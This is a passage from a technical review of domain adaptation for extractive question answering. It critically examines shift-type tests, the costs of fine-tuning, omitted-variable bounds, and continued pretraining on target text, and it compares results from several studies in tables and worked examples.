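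The second half treats the reader's probabilities over candidate answers in a similar way, but comparing them with gold did not work because they were always closer to uniform, even on the reader's own Wikipedia questions. The team therefore defined the answer gap as the distance from uniform on source questions, 0.29, minus the distance on target questions. A gap near zero means that the reader's probabilities are about as concentrated on target questions as on source questions.

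| Dataset | Input score | Answer gap | Verdict | F1, no adaptation | F1, best method without target examples | F1, data generated from eight target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 0.62 | −0.01 | none | 34.6 | 38.8 | 37.7 |
| BioASQ | 0.30 | 0.18 | label | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Quasar-T (trivia) | 0.20 | 0.17 | label | 34.9 | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| Quasar-S (software) | −0.67 | 0.08 | covariate | 10.2 | 21.8 | 34.2 |
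| NewsQA | −0.20 | 0.18 | full | 18.6 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| CliCR | −0.88 | 0.24 | full | 6.1 | 10.6 | 19.4 |

Two methods used no target examples. One applied a question generator trained on Wikipedia to target passages, and the other blanked out a name in a target sentence and had the reader fill it in. The method in the last column gave eight target examples to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, which wrote about 8,000 one-sentence summaries of target passages. The team then turned these summaries into fill-in-the-blank items.

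The prediction was that generated data without target examples would be enough for label and covariate shifts but not for full ones. Taking the better method for each dataset, the average gain was 8.5 F1 points on the three datasets with a label or covariate shift and 3.5 on the two with a full shift, which fits the prediction. But SearchQA, which has "no shift" and should hardly have improved, gained 4.2 points, slightly more than BioASQ. The eight-example method was supposed to be most useful under full shift, but the three datasets with milder shifts gained more from it, 13.4 points on average. Dua and colleagues report an average gain of 12.1 points under full shift, but the scores they list for NewsQA and CliCR give an average of 9.0.

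"No shift" also describes the source model, not the data. In the same study, a reader trained on SearchQA's own questions reached 60.3 F1, about 26 points more than the unadapted model, even though the test found no shift on SearchQA. What counts as "close to zero" is also a matter of judgement, so the classification of Quasar-S, at 0.08, is somewhat uncertain. The 2022 version calls determining the type of shift "quite challenging".

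The larger objection is that the test needs labels. Someone with 100 labelled target examples is outside the passages-only setting and can measure how badly the source model does. The test adds a guess about the remedy, based on five shifted datasets, all in English. It also doesn't compare adaptation with using a different model. Without any passages, PaLM scored 61.5 on SearchQA and 55.3 on Quasar-T from what it had memorised, well above the adapted readers, but only 8.7 on NewsQA.

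### What fine-tuning on the source domain costs

The discussion so far has treated the model as fixed and only the data as changing. But fine-tuning on the source fits the model to one kind of text and one set of annotation habits, so it could cause part of the loss.

The main evidence that fine-tuning adds to the loss comes from the models that Awadalla and colleagues used without fine-tuning. On other datasets, these models scored well above what the line relating SQuAD scores to scores elsewhere would predict. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the passage and the question. In-context learning adds one or four solved SQuAD examples to the prompt, without changing any weights. SearchQA was an exception, where only the largest prompted models kept an advantage.

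The team then tested amounts of fine-tuning between none and full. They trained GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, two left-to-right models with over a billion parameters, on sets of SQuAD examples that doubled in size from 16 to 1,024, with three random samples at each size. SQuAD scores rose with every increase in examples, and effective robustness fell.

The best fully fine-tuned model and the best in-context model had similar average scores on the 15 target datasets, but the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The in-context model's greater robustness therefore came from its lower SQuAD score, and these results don't show that fine-tuning damages accuracy on the target domain. The two were also different models, and the in-context group included one with 175 billion parameters. Testing whether fine-tuning does this damage would require scoring the same model on the targets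 before and after fine-tuning.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern on a much simpler task, using formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Fine-tuning was better than in-context learning on the language being taught, but the two were almost equal on increasingly distant languages. Question answering has far messier rules, so this result is only suggestive.

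One explanation for why fine-tuning helps mostly on the source domain is that it damages general-purpose features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves a version of this for linear models. If the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer, does worse on the source but better on the target than updating every parameter. Updating everything at once adjusts the features to source inputs while the new output layer is still poor, leaving other inputs with features that no longer suit that layer. The paper proposes training the output layer first, then the rest.

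This agrees with one result in question answering. Models that Awadalla's team fine-tuned to write the answer as text, using their existing word-prediction layer, were more robust than models with a new span-selection layer. Adapters and LoRA fit less well, because they also freeze most weights but did not improve robustness.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model the habits of the annotators. Crowdsourced datasets often contain accidental patterns. The 2022 survey cites sentence-pair datasets in which a negation word indicates that the two sentences contradict each other, so a model can label the pair after reading only one of them. The equivalent in SQuAD might be a convention about where an answer ends, and learning it would raise the score on SQuAD but not on CliCR. Annotator habits cannot fully explain the loss, though. The 15 datasets mostly followed the average trend, and the exceptions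 Awadalla's team singled out did not include the Reddit and Amazon sets, whose annotators had SQuAD's instructions.

If the trouble is overfitting to the patterns of one dataset, training on several should help. Miller and colleagues tested systems from the MRQA shared task, which were trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The best of them, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon and was well above the line, but many of the others were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone. Varied training data can evidently help, though it is unclear why Delphi was more robust than the other systems.

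The prompted models also differ from the fine-tuned ones in size and pretraining text, so a better grasp of many kinds of language could explain their robustness too. A small experiment by Dua and colleagues complicates this explanation. They pretrained one reader on PubMed and another on general web text, fine-tuned both on Wikipedia questions plus generated data, and tested them on BioASQ. The biomedical reader was no better in any of four runs and up to 4.6 F1 points worse. They attributed this to the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning domains, but the test passages came from Wikipedia, so the biomedical pretraining had little chance to help.

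### Shifts that no text reveals

All adaptation methods that use unlabelled text assume that the relevant difference between domains is visible in that text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens when it is not. Some variables, such as who wrote or labelled the text, are absent from it. Others are in the text, where a human reader would notice them, but the model's internal representation loses them.

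In question answering, the instructions given to annotators can change the expected answer even when the passage and question stay the same. Two teams could want different answers about where Vernor Forrest died, and more unlabelled news articles would not show which convention applies.

A common correction for distribution shift is importance weighting. It multiplies the loss on each source example by the ratio of its probability in the target domain to its probability in the source domain, so that examples resembling target text count for more. A model can only estimate that ratio from its representation of the text. Lin and colleagues show that the resulting estimate of target loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{est}}$, can differ from the true one by at most

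$$|\mathcal{L}_{\text{est}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}|\;\le\;\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu .$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how poorly the representation predicts the loss on individual examples, and $\nu$ measures how unequal the weights are. Both can be computed from the data, but the other three quantities cannot, because they depend on the omitted variables. $C_Y$ and $C_D$ measure how much those variables would improve the prediction of the loss and of the weights, and $\rho$ measures how correlated the two improvements are. Adding the right-hand side to the estimated loss gives a worst case for chosen values of these three.

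One test used GPT-4.1 on two altered versions of a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. One version changed surface details and the other changed the logic of the problems. In both cases the standard correction for shift predicted better performance than the model achieved, and the error was larger when the logic changed. Representations from older models such as BERT were almost the same for the original problems and the ones with new logic, so any correction based on them would make almost no adjustment.

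Training for the worst case also helped on real text, up to a point. For a hate-speech classifier moved from Reddit to Gab, another social network, accuracy on Gab rose as the assumed strength of the omitted variables (the product $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$) increased to about 0.06, then fell. For a model predicting the emotional tone of sentences, the best value was about 0.8. None of the experiments involved extractive question answering, so the right range for that task is unknown.

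Lin and colleagues set the range without target labels by comparing the model's representation with a richer one and treating the difference as the omitted part. This can indicate how much information from the text a poor representation loses, but it cannot measure the effect of annotators' instructions, because those are not in the text.

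## Is weak modelling of the target domain's language the bottleneck?

Unlabelled text cannot show a model which answers the annotators wanted, but it can make the model better at reading the passages. How much that helps depends on how much of the accuracy lost on the new domain comes from weak reading. Nishida and colleagues hypothesised in 2019 that models do badly on an unfamiliar domain because they lack language-modelling capability for it.

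On this view, question answering requires two abilities that a model can learn from different data. It can learn to extract answers by training on labelled source questions, and to interpret target passages by training on unlabelled target text. A BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD can already extract answers, but it would struggle with a PubMed abstract because its training data contained few similar sentences.

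If weak modelling of the target domain's language is the bottleneck, training on target passages should recover accuracy without any target questions or answers. The gain should be largest in a domain missing from both the source data and the pretraining corpus, because the model has the most to learn there. The model should also get better at predicting words in target text, since that improvement is the supposed cause of the gain.

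### Scores with and without target text

Nishida and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT, with either SQuAD or NewsQA as the source, and tested each model on the other four datasets. The unlabelled text was CNN articles for NewsQA, PubMed abstracts for BioASQ, and passages from the dataset's own training set for each of the other targets. Their multi-task model takes one word-prediction step on target text for every ten question-answering steps on source data. A sequential version, which trains on the target text first, did about as well, so the table gives only the multi-task scores.

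The last column shows how much of the recoverable loss the text recovered, where $F$ is the F1 score:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{F_{\text{adapted}}-F_{\text{baseline}}}{F_{\text{reference}}-F_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

| Source → target | Baseline (EM/F1) | With target text (EM/F1) | Target-trained reference (EM/F1) | F1 gain | Share of F1 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → NewsQA | 35.2/50.7 | 35.9/51.4 | 41.5/56.0 | +0.7 | 13% |
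| SQuAD → BioASQ | 41.1/53.6 | 45.4/57.8 | none | +4.2 | – |
| SQuAD → DuoRC | 24.5/33.0 | 25.5/34.1 | 20.2/27.2 | +1.1 | – |
| SQuAD → Natural Questions | 44.4/57.5 | 43.8/56.7 | 58.9/72.2 | −0.8 | −5% |
| NewsQA → SQuAD | 59.8/73.9 | 60.6/75.8 | 80.9/88.4 | +1.9 | 13% |
| NewsQA → BioASQ | 34.5/48.3 | 36.8/50.3 | none | +2.0 | – |
| NewsQA → DuoRC | 22.5/31.2 | 23.8/32.3 | 20.2/27.2 | +1.1 | – |
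| NewsQA → Natural Questions | 39.0/52.7 | 42.0/56.2 | 58.9/72.2 | +3.5 | 18% |

Target text raised F1 in seven of the eight pairs, so the hypothesis is right that a model can improve without target questions. But the text closed at most 18% of the gap in the four pairs where the share can be computed. For NewsQA to SQuAD, it closed only 0.8 of the 21.1-point gap in exact match, or about 4%. These shares are low if weak modelling of the target domain's language is the bottleneck, but they don't settle the question, because the target-trained reference also learns the annotators' habits, which can't be learned from passages alone.

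The share of the gap closed can't be calculated for BioASQ, because its extractive version has no training set for a reference model. The gain of 4.2 points would be 9% of the gap if a reference model could score 100, and about 26% if it could score only 70. DuoRC has a reference model, but it scores lower than the unadapted model, so the formula would give −19% for the SQuAD-trained model even though adaptation improved that model. Nishida and colleagues think the DuoRC training data is too hard to learn from, because its passages are long and share little wording with the questions. Their reference score is close to the one in the original DuoRC paper, so a faulty training run is unlikely.

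### Whether the gains follow the prediction

The results with SQuAD as the source fit the hypothesis well. The largest gain is on biomedical text, which is missing from both SQuAD and BERT's pretraining corpus. BioASQ has only 1,504 questions, so each exact-match score has a sampling error of about ±2.5 points, but the 4.3-point gain is probably real.

The results on news are harder to explain this way. BERT's pretraining corpus contained no news either, yet the SQuAD-trained model gained only 0.7 F1 from CNN articles. One possible reason is that edited news is so close to Wikipedia that BERT already models it well. The small loss that Miller and colleagues measured on New York Times articles supports this. If so, most of the gap on NewsQA comes from its questions and answers.

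The results with NewsQA as the source go against the prediction. The largest gain, 3.5 points, is on Natural Questions, although its passages come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining data. The gain on BioASQ, the least familiar domain, is only 2.0 points. Nishida and colleagues conclude that the news-trained model successfully adapted to Wikipedia. The hypothesis can hold here only if fine-tuning on news made BERT worse at modelling Wikipedia text and the extra passages restored that ability. That is possible, but it differs from the claim about unseen domains.

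They also blame the HTML tags in Natural Questions passages for the failure to adapt from SQuAD, since a model trained on plain text has to learn a new format. But the same passages helped the model trained on NewsQA, which is also plain text, so the tags cannot be the whole reason.

The choice of source dataset made a bigger difference on BioASQ than training on PubMed abstracts did. Before either model had seen biomedical text, the SQuAD-trained model scored 5.3 F1 points higher than the NewsQA-trained one. After training on PubMed abstracts, the NewsQA-trained model was still 3.3 points behind the unadapted SQuAD model. A team with a choice of labelled datasets should probably compare them before collecting any target text.

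### Signs of regularisation

Nishida and colleagues also varied the number of PubMed passages. With 500 passages, the SQuAD-trained model gained 3.7 EM points and 3.3 F1 points on BioASQ. With 26,280, the most their schedule could use, it gained 4.3 and 4.2. So 2% of the passages were enough for about four-fifths of the F1 gain. If the number of word-prediction steps stayed the same, as their algorithm implies, the model saw each of the 500 passages about 53 times, with different words hidden each time.

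A model seems unlikely to learn the language of biomedicine from 500 abstracts. Perhaps it only needs the most common terms and sentence patterns. Much of the gain may instead be regularisation, where the extra task keeps the model from fitting its training questions too closely. Predicting words in almost any text might do that, because it forces the layers that both tasks share to stay useful for something other than SQuAD.

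The scores on the source domain, the dataset that supplied the models' training questions, support the same conclusion. Models trained on NewsQA scored higher on NewsQA after adaptation, although the researchers had expected that adaptation might lower scores on the source domain.

| Unlabelled text added to NewsQA training | F1 gain on that text's dataset | F1 gain on NewsQA itself |
|---|---|---|
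| Wikipedia passages from SQuAD | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| PubMed abstracts | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Film plots from DuoRC | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Wikipedia pages with HTML | +3.5 | +1.4 |

Adapting the model to film plots improved its answers about news more than its answers about films. Adapting it to PubMed abstracts raised its NewsQA score by a point, half the gain on BioASQ, though the abstracts cannot have taught it much about CNN's prose. Nishida and colleagues suggest that adaptation has a general effect on how well the model handles unseen examples.

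Models trained on SQuAD don't show the side effect. Their SQuAD scores stayed between 88.3 and 88.5 with extra text, against 88.4 without it. The transfer from SQuAD to BioASQ is therefore the study's best evidence that the model learned something about the target's language. It isn't conclusive, since regularisation could improve performance on unfamiliar questions without affecting it on familiar ones.

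The experiment lacks a control model that does the same amount of word prediction on unrelated text before being tested on the target's questions. The researchers had already trained one, the SQuAD model that was also trained to predict words in film plots, and needed only to score it on BioASQ. A gain close to 4.2 points would have suggested that the improvement came from regularisation, and a gain near zero that it came from learning the target's language. They also didn't report word-prediction loss on target text before and after adaptation, so readers can't check whether the models that got better at predicting words were the ones that got better at answering questions.

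### The same control in other experiments

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) reports this control for text classification. The team took RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on a larger and more varied corpus, and trained it further on billions of tokens from one of four domains. They then fine-tuned it on labelled classification tasks from those domains. For each task, they also tested a version that had been further trained on text from an unrelated domain.

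RoBERTa scored 81.9 on classifying relations between chemicals and proteins with no extra training text, 84.2 after training on biomedical papers and 79.4 after training on Amazon reviews. Across eight tasks, unrelated text lowered the score in five, left it unchanged in one and raised it in two. The two that improved were computer science tasks, with news as the unrelated text. On one of them, labelling relations in scientific abstracts, news raised the score by 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for computer science papers. So the relevance of the text usually matters, though some of the benefit can come from extra training on unrelated text.

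This control doesn't carry over directly to question answering without labels, because Gururangan's team fine-tuned on labelled target data. They also used far more text. Training on billions of tokens of Amazon reviews can overwrite a model's knowledge of science, whereas training on a small amount of text alongside source questions might only stabilise the model.

In *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024) trained a T5 model to judge the sentiment of clothing reviews and tested it on film reviews, without using film-review labels in training. Before the labelled training, they added a word-prediction phase of fixed length and varied only its text. Accuracy on film reviews was 76.5% after word prediction on clothing reviews alone, 82.3% after film reviews alone and 83.3% after both. Accuracy on clothing reviews stayed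 around 93% in every case. Because the phase length was fixed, extra training alone cannot explain the gain of about six points from seeing film-review text.

Their explanation of why training on masked words works suits sentiment analysis better than span selection. Filling the blank in "I really _ the movie, it was a fascinating watch" requires a model to use "fascinating" as a sign of praise, so the task trains it in sentiment analysis without sentiment labels. Predicting hidden words in a passage about nail disorders gives no comparable training in matching a question to a span.

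*Task Transfer and Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Question Answering* (Pan, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test in extractive question answering. It compares RoBERTa-base trained on target-domain text and then fine-tuned on SQuAD with a model fine-tuned only on SQuAD.

| F1 on target questions | MoviesQA | NewsQA | BioQA | CovidQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 67.1 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
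| Target text, then SQuAD | 60.7 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 47.2 |

Further pretraining on target-domain text hurt performance on films and news, made no difference on biomedical questions, and helped only on COVID-19. For news and biomedicine, Pan and colleagues used the adapted weights that Gururangan's team had released, so we can compare changes in word prediction with changes in question answering. On news, RoBERTa's loss on masked words rose from 1.08 to 1.16 after the extra pretraining and F1 fell by 2.6, which fits the hypothesis. On biomedical papers, the loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99, but F1 on BioQA did not improve.

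A mismatch between the extra text and the test passages may explain the BioQA result. The extra text consisted of full research papers, while BioQA is a biomedical subset of a web-search dataset, with questions such as "What is hemophilia?". A model can become much better at predicting the words of journal articles without improving much on pages written for the public. Pan and colleagues think the method depends on how closely the extra text resembles the test passages.

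CovidQA is the best case for the hypothesis. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its pretraining corpus could not have covered the disease. A model trained on CovidQA's own labelled questions scored 52.1, so the unlabelled text closed 5.2 points of the 10.1-point gap, or about half. This is several times the share in any of Nishida's pairs. However, the text came from the same collection of articles as the test questions, so the model may have trained on the passages it was later tested on. The result is encouraging for an organisation adapting a model to its own manuals, which would be in the same position, but it is weaker evidence about learning a domain's language in general.

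Some of the remaining errors had little to do with language. When asked what sugar is in RNA, the model trained on biomedical text returned "ribose, whereas the sugar in DNA is deoxyribose". The reference was "ribose", so the answer gets an F1 of 25 even though the model read the passage correctly. Pan's team chose this example to show the strengths of a rival method, and it doesn't show how common such errors are.

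Baidu, one of the teams in the shared task that Fisch and colleagues organised, also trained language models on extra raw text from the domains of science questions and search snippets, but left those models out of its final system. The accuracy of the entries in that task depended on the pretrained model they used, which Nishida and colleagues cite in their favour. But better pretrained models differ from worse ones in many ways besides how well they fit the target domain's text.

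### A bound on what better word prediction can do

Some theory supports the idea that a better language model should do better on other tasks. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) proved a bound for text classification in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. They start from the observation that many classification tasks can be rephrased as sentence completion. For example, one can judge a film review by adding "This movie is" at the end and comparing how likely "good" and "boring" are as the next word.

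Let $p^*_s$ be the true probabilities of each possible next word after a text $s$, and let $p_s$ be the model's estimates. The bound is

$$\ell_{\text{task}}\;\le\;\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss of the best linear classifier that uses the model's next-word probabilities as its input.

The term $\varepsilon$ is the model's excess loss, the amount by which its average cross-entropy on the pretraining distribution exceeds the lowest value any model could reach. It is the only term that measures language modelling itself.

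The terms $\tau$ and $B$ describe the task. $\tau$ is the loss that would remain if we classified each text by a weighted sum of the true probabilities $p^*_s$, with no weight larger than $B$ in absolute value. No amount of text can reduce it. $B$ can be small if the words that reveal the label are likely to come next, which may be why a prompt such as "This movie is" helps.

The last term, $\gamma$, measures how well pretraining covered the task's texts. It is the largest number for which every text is at least $\gamma$ times as probable in the pretraining distribution as in the task's distribution. It equals 1 if the two distributions are the same and shrinks as the task's texts become rarer in pretraining.

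The proof has three steps. Let $v$ be the vector of weights in the classifier that achieves $\tau$. Using $p_s$ in place of $p^*_s$ changes the loss by at most the root mean square of the error $v\cdot(p_s-p^*_s)$ over the task's texts, because the loss function never changes faster than its input. Measuring that error over the pretraining distribution instead costs a factor of $1/\gamma$. Finally, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when the cross-entropy between them is close to its minimum, gives

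$$\big(v\cdot(p_s-p^*_s)\big)^2\;\le\;2B^2\,\varepsilon_s,$$

with $\varepsilon_s$ the excess loss on the text $s$. Averaging over texts turns $\varepsilon_s$ into $\varepsilon$.

For example, with the invented values $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, weak word prediction adds at most 0.20 to the loss if pretraining covered the task's texts perfectly ($\gamma=1$). If those texts made up a tenth of the pretraining distribution ($\gamma=0.1$), the limit is 0.63. If the distribution gave them no probability, no positive $\gamma$ exists and there is no guarantee. This matches the prediction of Nishida and colleagues that target text is most valuable in a domain the model has never seen, since training on target text raises $\gamma$ and lowers the error on that text.

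The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the case where all the model's errors fall on the task's texts. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version, in which the coefficient is close to 1 if the errors are spread evenly. In their experiments with GPT-2, the probabilities of at most 30 indicative words were enough to classify the sentiment of film reviews with 82.6% accuracy. A linear classifier on GPT-2's internal features reached 87.5%.

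The theorem supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis, though. It guarantees a low loss for a model that predicts words well enough, but it does not show that a model that predicts them badly must lose accuracy, or that poor word prediction caused an observed loss. Halving $\varepsilon$ also lowers the second term by only 29%.

Its assumptions also don't fit extractive question answering well. It covers linear classifiers on fixed features from models that predict the next word, and Saunshi and colleagues leave BERT and fine-tuning to future work. It assumes the best linear classifier for the target task, whereas an adapted question-answering model reuses an answer layer trained on the source domain. And the answer to a question is a position in a passage, so it can't be inferred from the probabilities of a short list of words.

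### Word prediction and answers in newer models

Later studies of continued pretraining usually report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 27 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. If weak language modelling were the bottleneck, lowering perplexity on target text should improve the answers.

Better modelling of the target domain's language improves question answering unevenly. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 100 million parameters on general text, then on about 3 billion tokens of medical web text. Perplexity on medical validation text fell from 27.3 early in the medical phase to 13.6 at its end. Accuracy stayed very low on two sets of medical exam questions, which the model must answer from memory. Most of the gains were on PubMedQA, which supplies the relevant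 abstract with each question.

That split favours the hypothesis for extractive question answering, because an extractive model always has the passage. But Rahman's team also fine-tuned a separate model on each benchmark's labelled questions (211,269 for PubMedQA and 10,178 for one of the exam sets), so the labels may account for much of the results.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found a case where the training that was best for predicting words was not the best for answering questions. They resumed the original pretraining run of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, for 100 steps and mixed in documents that were new to it. One model trained on repeated copies of the documents, and another trained on the same number of tokens of rewritten versions only, written as textbook chapters, blog posts and questions with answers. The first model gave a higher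 probability to the exact missing words in statements taken from the documents, with an average log probability of −10.0 against −12.0. The second answered more multiple-choice questions about the same facts correctly, 42.3% against 37.2%.

Perplexity is a poor guide to knowledge in other experiments too. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes models whose perplexity on Wikipedia and scientific papers rose after further training on one narrow set of documents. The size of the rise differed considerably between variants, yet all of them did about equally well on trivia questions after fine-tuning. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) reports training Llama 2 7B on twelve domains of scientific text in turn, each closer to AI research than the one before. Perplexity did not clearly correlate with how the resulting models ranked on a reference benchmark. Both experiments tested what a model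 remembers, and reading a supplied passage could depend more on fluency in the domain's language. They still make it unsafe to use perplexity as a substitute for accuracy when no target labels exist.

### Finding the step that fails

In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues at Hitachi (2026) devised a test that locates the failure when a model still does poorly after training on the target domain's text, so that a team can tell what to fix. Their target domain was JP1, Hitachi's software for managing IT systems. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 193 JP1 documents mixed with general Japanese text, then fine-tuned it on 12,305 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written from the manuals. They tested the model on ten real customer questions that had been too hard for the service desk.

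One study divided answering into recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion and composing a reply. To test whether a model could do a step unaided, it put the ideal result of that step into the prompt and measured how much the answers improved. The ideal facts were extracts from the manuals, and the ideal conclusions came from interviews with a JP1 expert. If the answers get much better once the facts are in the prompt, the model was failing to recall them. The model wrote ten answers to each question, and a second language model marked them against the expert's checklist.

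The adapted model succeeded 39% of the time with no added information in its prompt. The unadapted model did equally well when its prompt included the ideal facts, so training on the manuals had fixed its recall of facts. The adapted model did much better when it also had the ideal conclusions, but still fell short of 100%, so both reasoning and composing the answer remained weak. GPT-4o, which had no special JP1 training, exceeded 90% once it had the ideal conclusions.

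The test had only ten questions, so each one is worth ten percentage points and the exact percentages mean little. The pattern is still relevant to extractive question answering, where the passage is always in the prompt. The nearest equivalent in this test is the unadapted model with the ideal facts. It had the right text and still failed about 60% of the time, so better recall of the manuals could not have helped it.

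Tsunokake and colleagues also tried one pass of fine-tuning instead of three, and tried leaving out the general Japanese text. Each change improved the model's perplexity on the relevant manual extracts, the second only slightly, but made its answers worse when the ideal conclusions were in the prompt. The model had memorised more of the manuals and lost some of its ability to write a proper reply.

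JP1 experts then rated answers to 20 questions, including the original ten. They found 10 of the adapted model's answers useful, compared with 8 from GPT-4o and 7 from the unadapted Qwen model, with or without retrieval. The adapted model's lead of three answers over the unadapted one is small, and 9 of its 10 useful answers contained some misinformation. The experts called two of the Qwen model's answers with retrieval very useful, compared with one of the adapted model's. Training the adapted model also took 80 hours on 24 high-end graphics processors.

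A model may also fail because it lacks background knowledge that a passage assumes, even if it models the passage's language well. Lee's team tested OLMo-2 models with multiple-choice questions on the background assumed by 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, all published after the models' training data ended. After training on machine-written textbooks that covered this background, the 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 68.6% to 72.7%.

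The gap is therefore real, and text can narrow it, at least when written for the purpose. It is less clear whether filling the gap helps a model learn the documents themselves. Lee and colleagues compared adding the textbooks with spending the same number of tokens on more paraphrases of the documents, and measured the rise in log probability of the correct words in statements about each document. For facts stated outright, the paraphrases did better, with a rise of 7.35 against 6.68. For conclusions that a reader would have to infer, the two were level, at 3.95 and 3.97. The textbooks helped with inferences on court opinions and slightly hurt them on computer science papers.

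## Continued pretraining on target text before fine-tuning

A model may answer questions in the target domain badly because it models that domain's language badly, and continued pretraining is the simplest way to address this. Developers train the pretrained model to predict words in target passages, then fine-tune it on source questions. The method needs no target questions and hardly any new code. Teams now apply it to models several hundred times the size of BERT, with results that range from large gains to large losses.

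### The recipe, with one sentence worked through

The sequential version that Nishida and colleagues tested on BERT has three steps:

1. Add a word-prediction layer to the pretrained model and train the whole network to fill in hidden words in target passages.
2. Replace that layer with the start and end vectors, and fine-tune the whole network on source question-answer pairs.
3. Use the result on target questions without further changes.

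Step 1 uses the same loss as BERT's original pretraining. BERT's procedure selects 15% of the tokens, replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at each selected position, and the loss is averaged over these positions.

The sentence "Warfarin prevents clots by blocking the enzyme that recycles vitamin K in the liver" has 14 words, so masking hides about two of them, say "clots" and "K". If BERT gives the correct words probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20 (all probabilities here are invented), the losses are 3.00 and 1.61, with a mean of 2.30. If training on PubMed abstracts raises the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.90, the mean loss falls to 0.31. To fill the first blank, the model needs some link between the drug and clotting, which could also help it read an abstract about warfarin. The model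 learns to match a question to a span only in step 2.

### Why fine-tuning comes last

Nishida and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on questions before pretraining on target text causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses its ability to find an answer span.

The order matters because the answer layer scores each token by $S\cdot T_i$, which works only if $S$ fits the vectors $T_i$ that the network produces. The word-prediction loss doesn't involve $S$, so training on it changes the network but leaves $S$ unchanged. Suppose, in an invented example with two-number vectors, that $S=(1,0)$, the correct first word of the answer has $T=(3,1)$, and another word has $T=(2,4)$. The scores are 3 and 2, so the model starts its answer in the right place. More word-prediction training could change the correct word's vector to $(1,3)$ without raising the loss, as long as the word-prediction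 layer changes to match. The correct word would then score 1, and the model would start its answer at the other word. When fine-tuning comes last, $S$ and $E$ learn to fit the network after it has been trained on the target text.

Fine-tuning on source questions after pretraining on target text updates the same weights, so the model may forget some of what it learned about the target's language. On BioASQ, the sequential model gained 3.5 F1 points, slightly less than the multi-task version, but the difference is too small to prove that forgetting occurred.

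### Four domains and eight classification tasks

Later papers on continued pretraining usually start from a 2020 study by Gururangan and colleagues, who tested whether RoBERTa still benefited from it after training on 160 gigabytes of varied text. They measured how far each of four domains was from that text by comparing vocabularies. For each domain, they listed the 10,000 most frequent words in a sample of documents, leaving out words such as "the", and counted how many were also on a list for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's corpus was not public, so they built its list from similar sources. News and reviews shared many words with RoBERTa's list, while biomedical and computer science papers shared far fewer. The team expected continued pretraining to help more in the more distant domains.

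Gururangan et al. (2020) trained RoBERTa for one pass over each domain's text. They also tried an alternative that takes less computation, training it for 100 passes over only the unlabelled texts of each classification task. The table gives the gain in F1, averaged over two tasks in each domain.

| Domain | Domain text (billion tokens) | Masked-word loss before and after | Gain from domain text | Gain from the task's own text | Gain from both |
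|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 8.1 | 1.63, 1.34 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Biomedical papers | 7.6 | 1.32, 0.99 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.1 | 2.10, 1.93 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| News | 6.7 | 1.08, 1.16 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The two distant domains gained more from domain text, as the team expected, but the large gain in computer science comes mostly from one task. The score for classifying why one paper cites another rose from 63.0 to 75.4, but that task has only 139 test examples. The gain on the other computer science task was less than a third as large.

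Masked-word loss would have predicted the gains from continued pretraining less accurately than the vocabulary lists. Continued pretraining on reviews helped little, even though RoBERTa's loss was highest there. A high loss can simply mean that the text is hard for any model to predict. The bound that Saunshi and colleagues proved depends on how far a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss for Amazon reviews.

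On news and reviews, further pretraining on the small amount of task text helped more than further pretraining on billions of tokens from the wider domain. Domain labels such as "news" and "reviews" are coarse. The two domains share 40% of their frequent words, and a RoBERTa model further pretrained on news did about as well on the two review tasks as the original model.

None of the eight tasks was question answering. When Pan and colleagues later tried the released news and biomedical weights on extractive question answering, they found no gain. Their one success, on COVID-19 questions, used text from the same collection as the test passages. This fits the pattern in the table, where closely matched text works well even in small amounts.

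### Which words to hide

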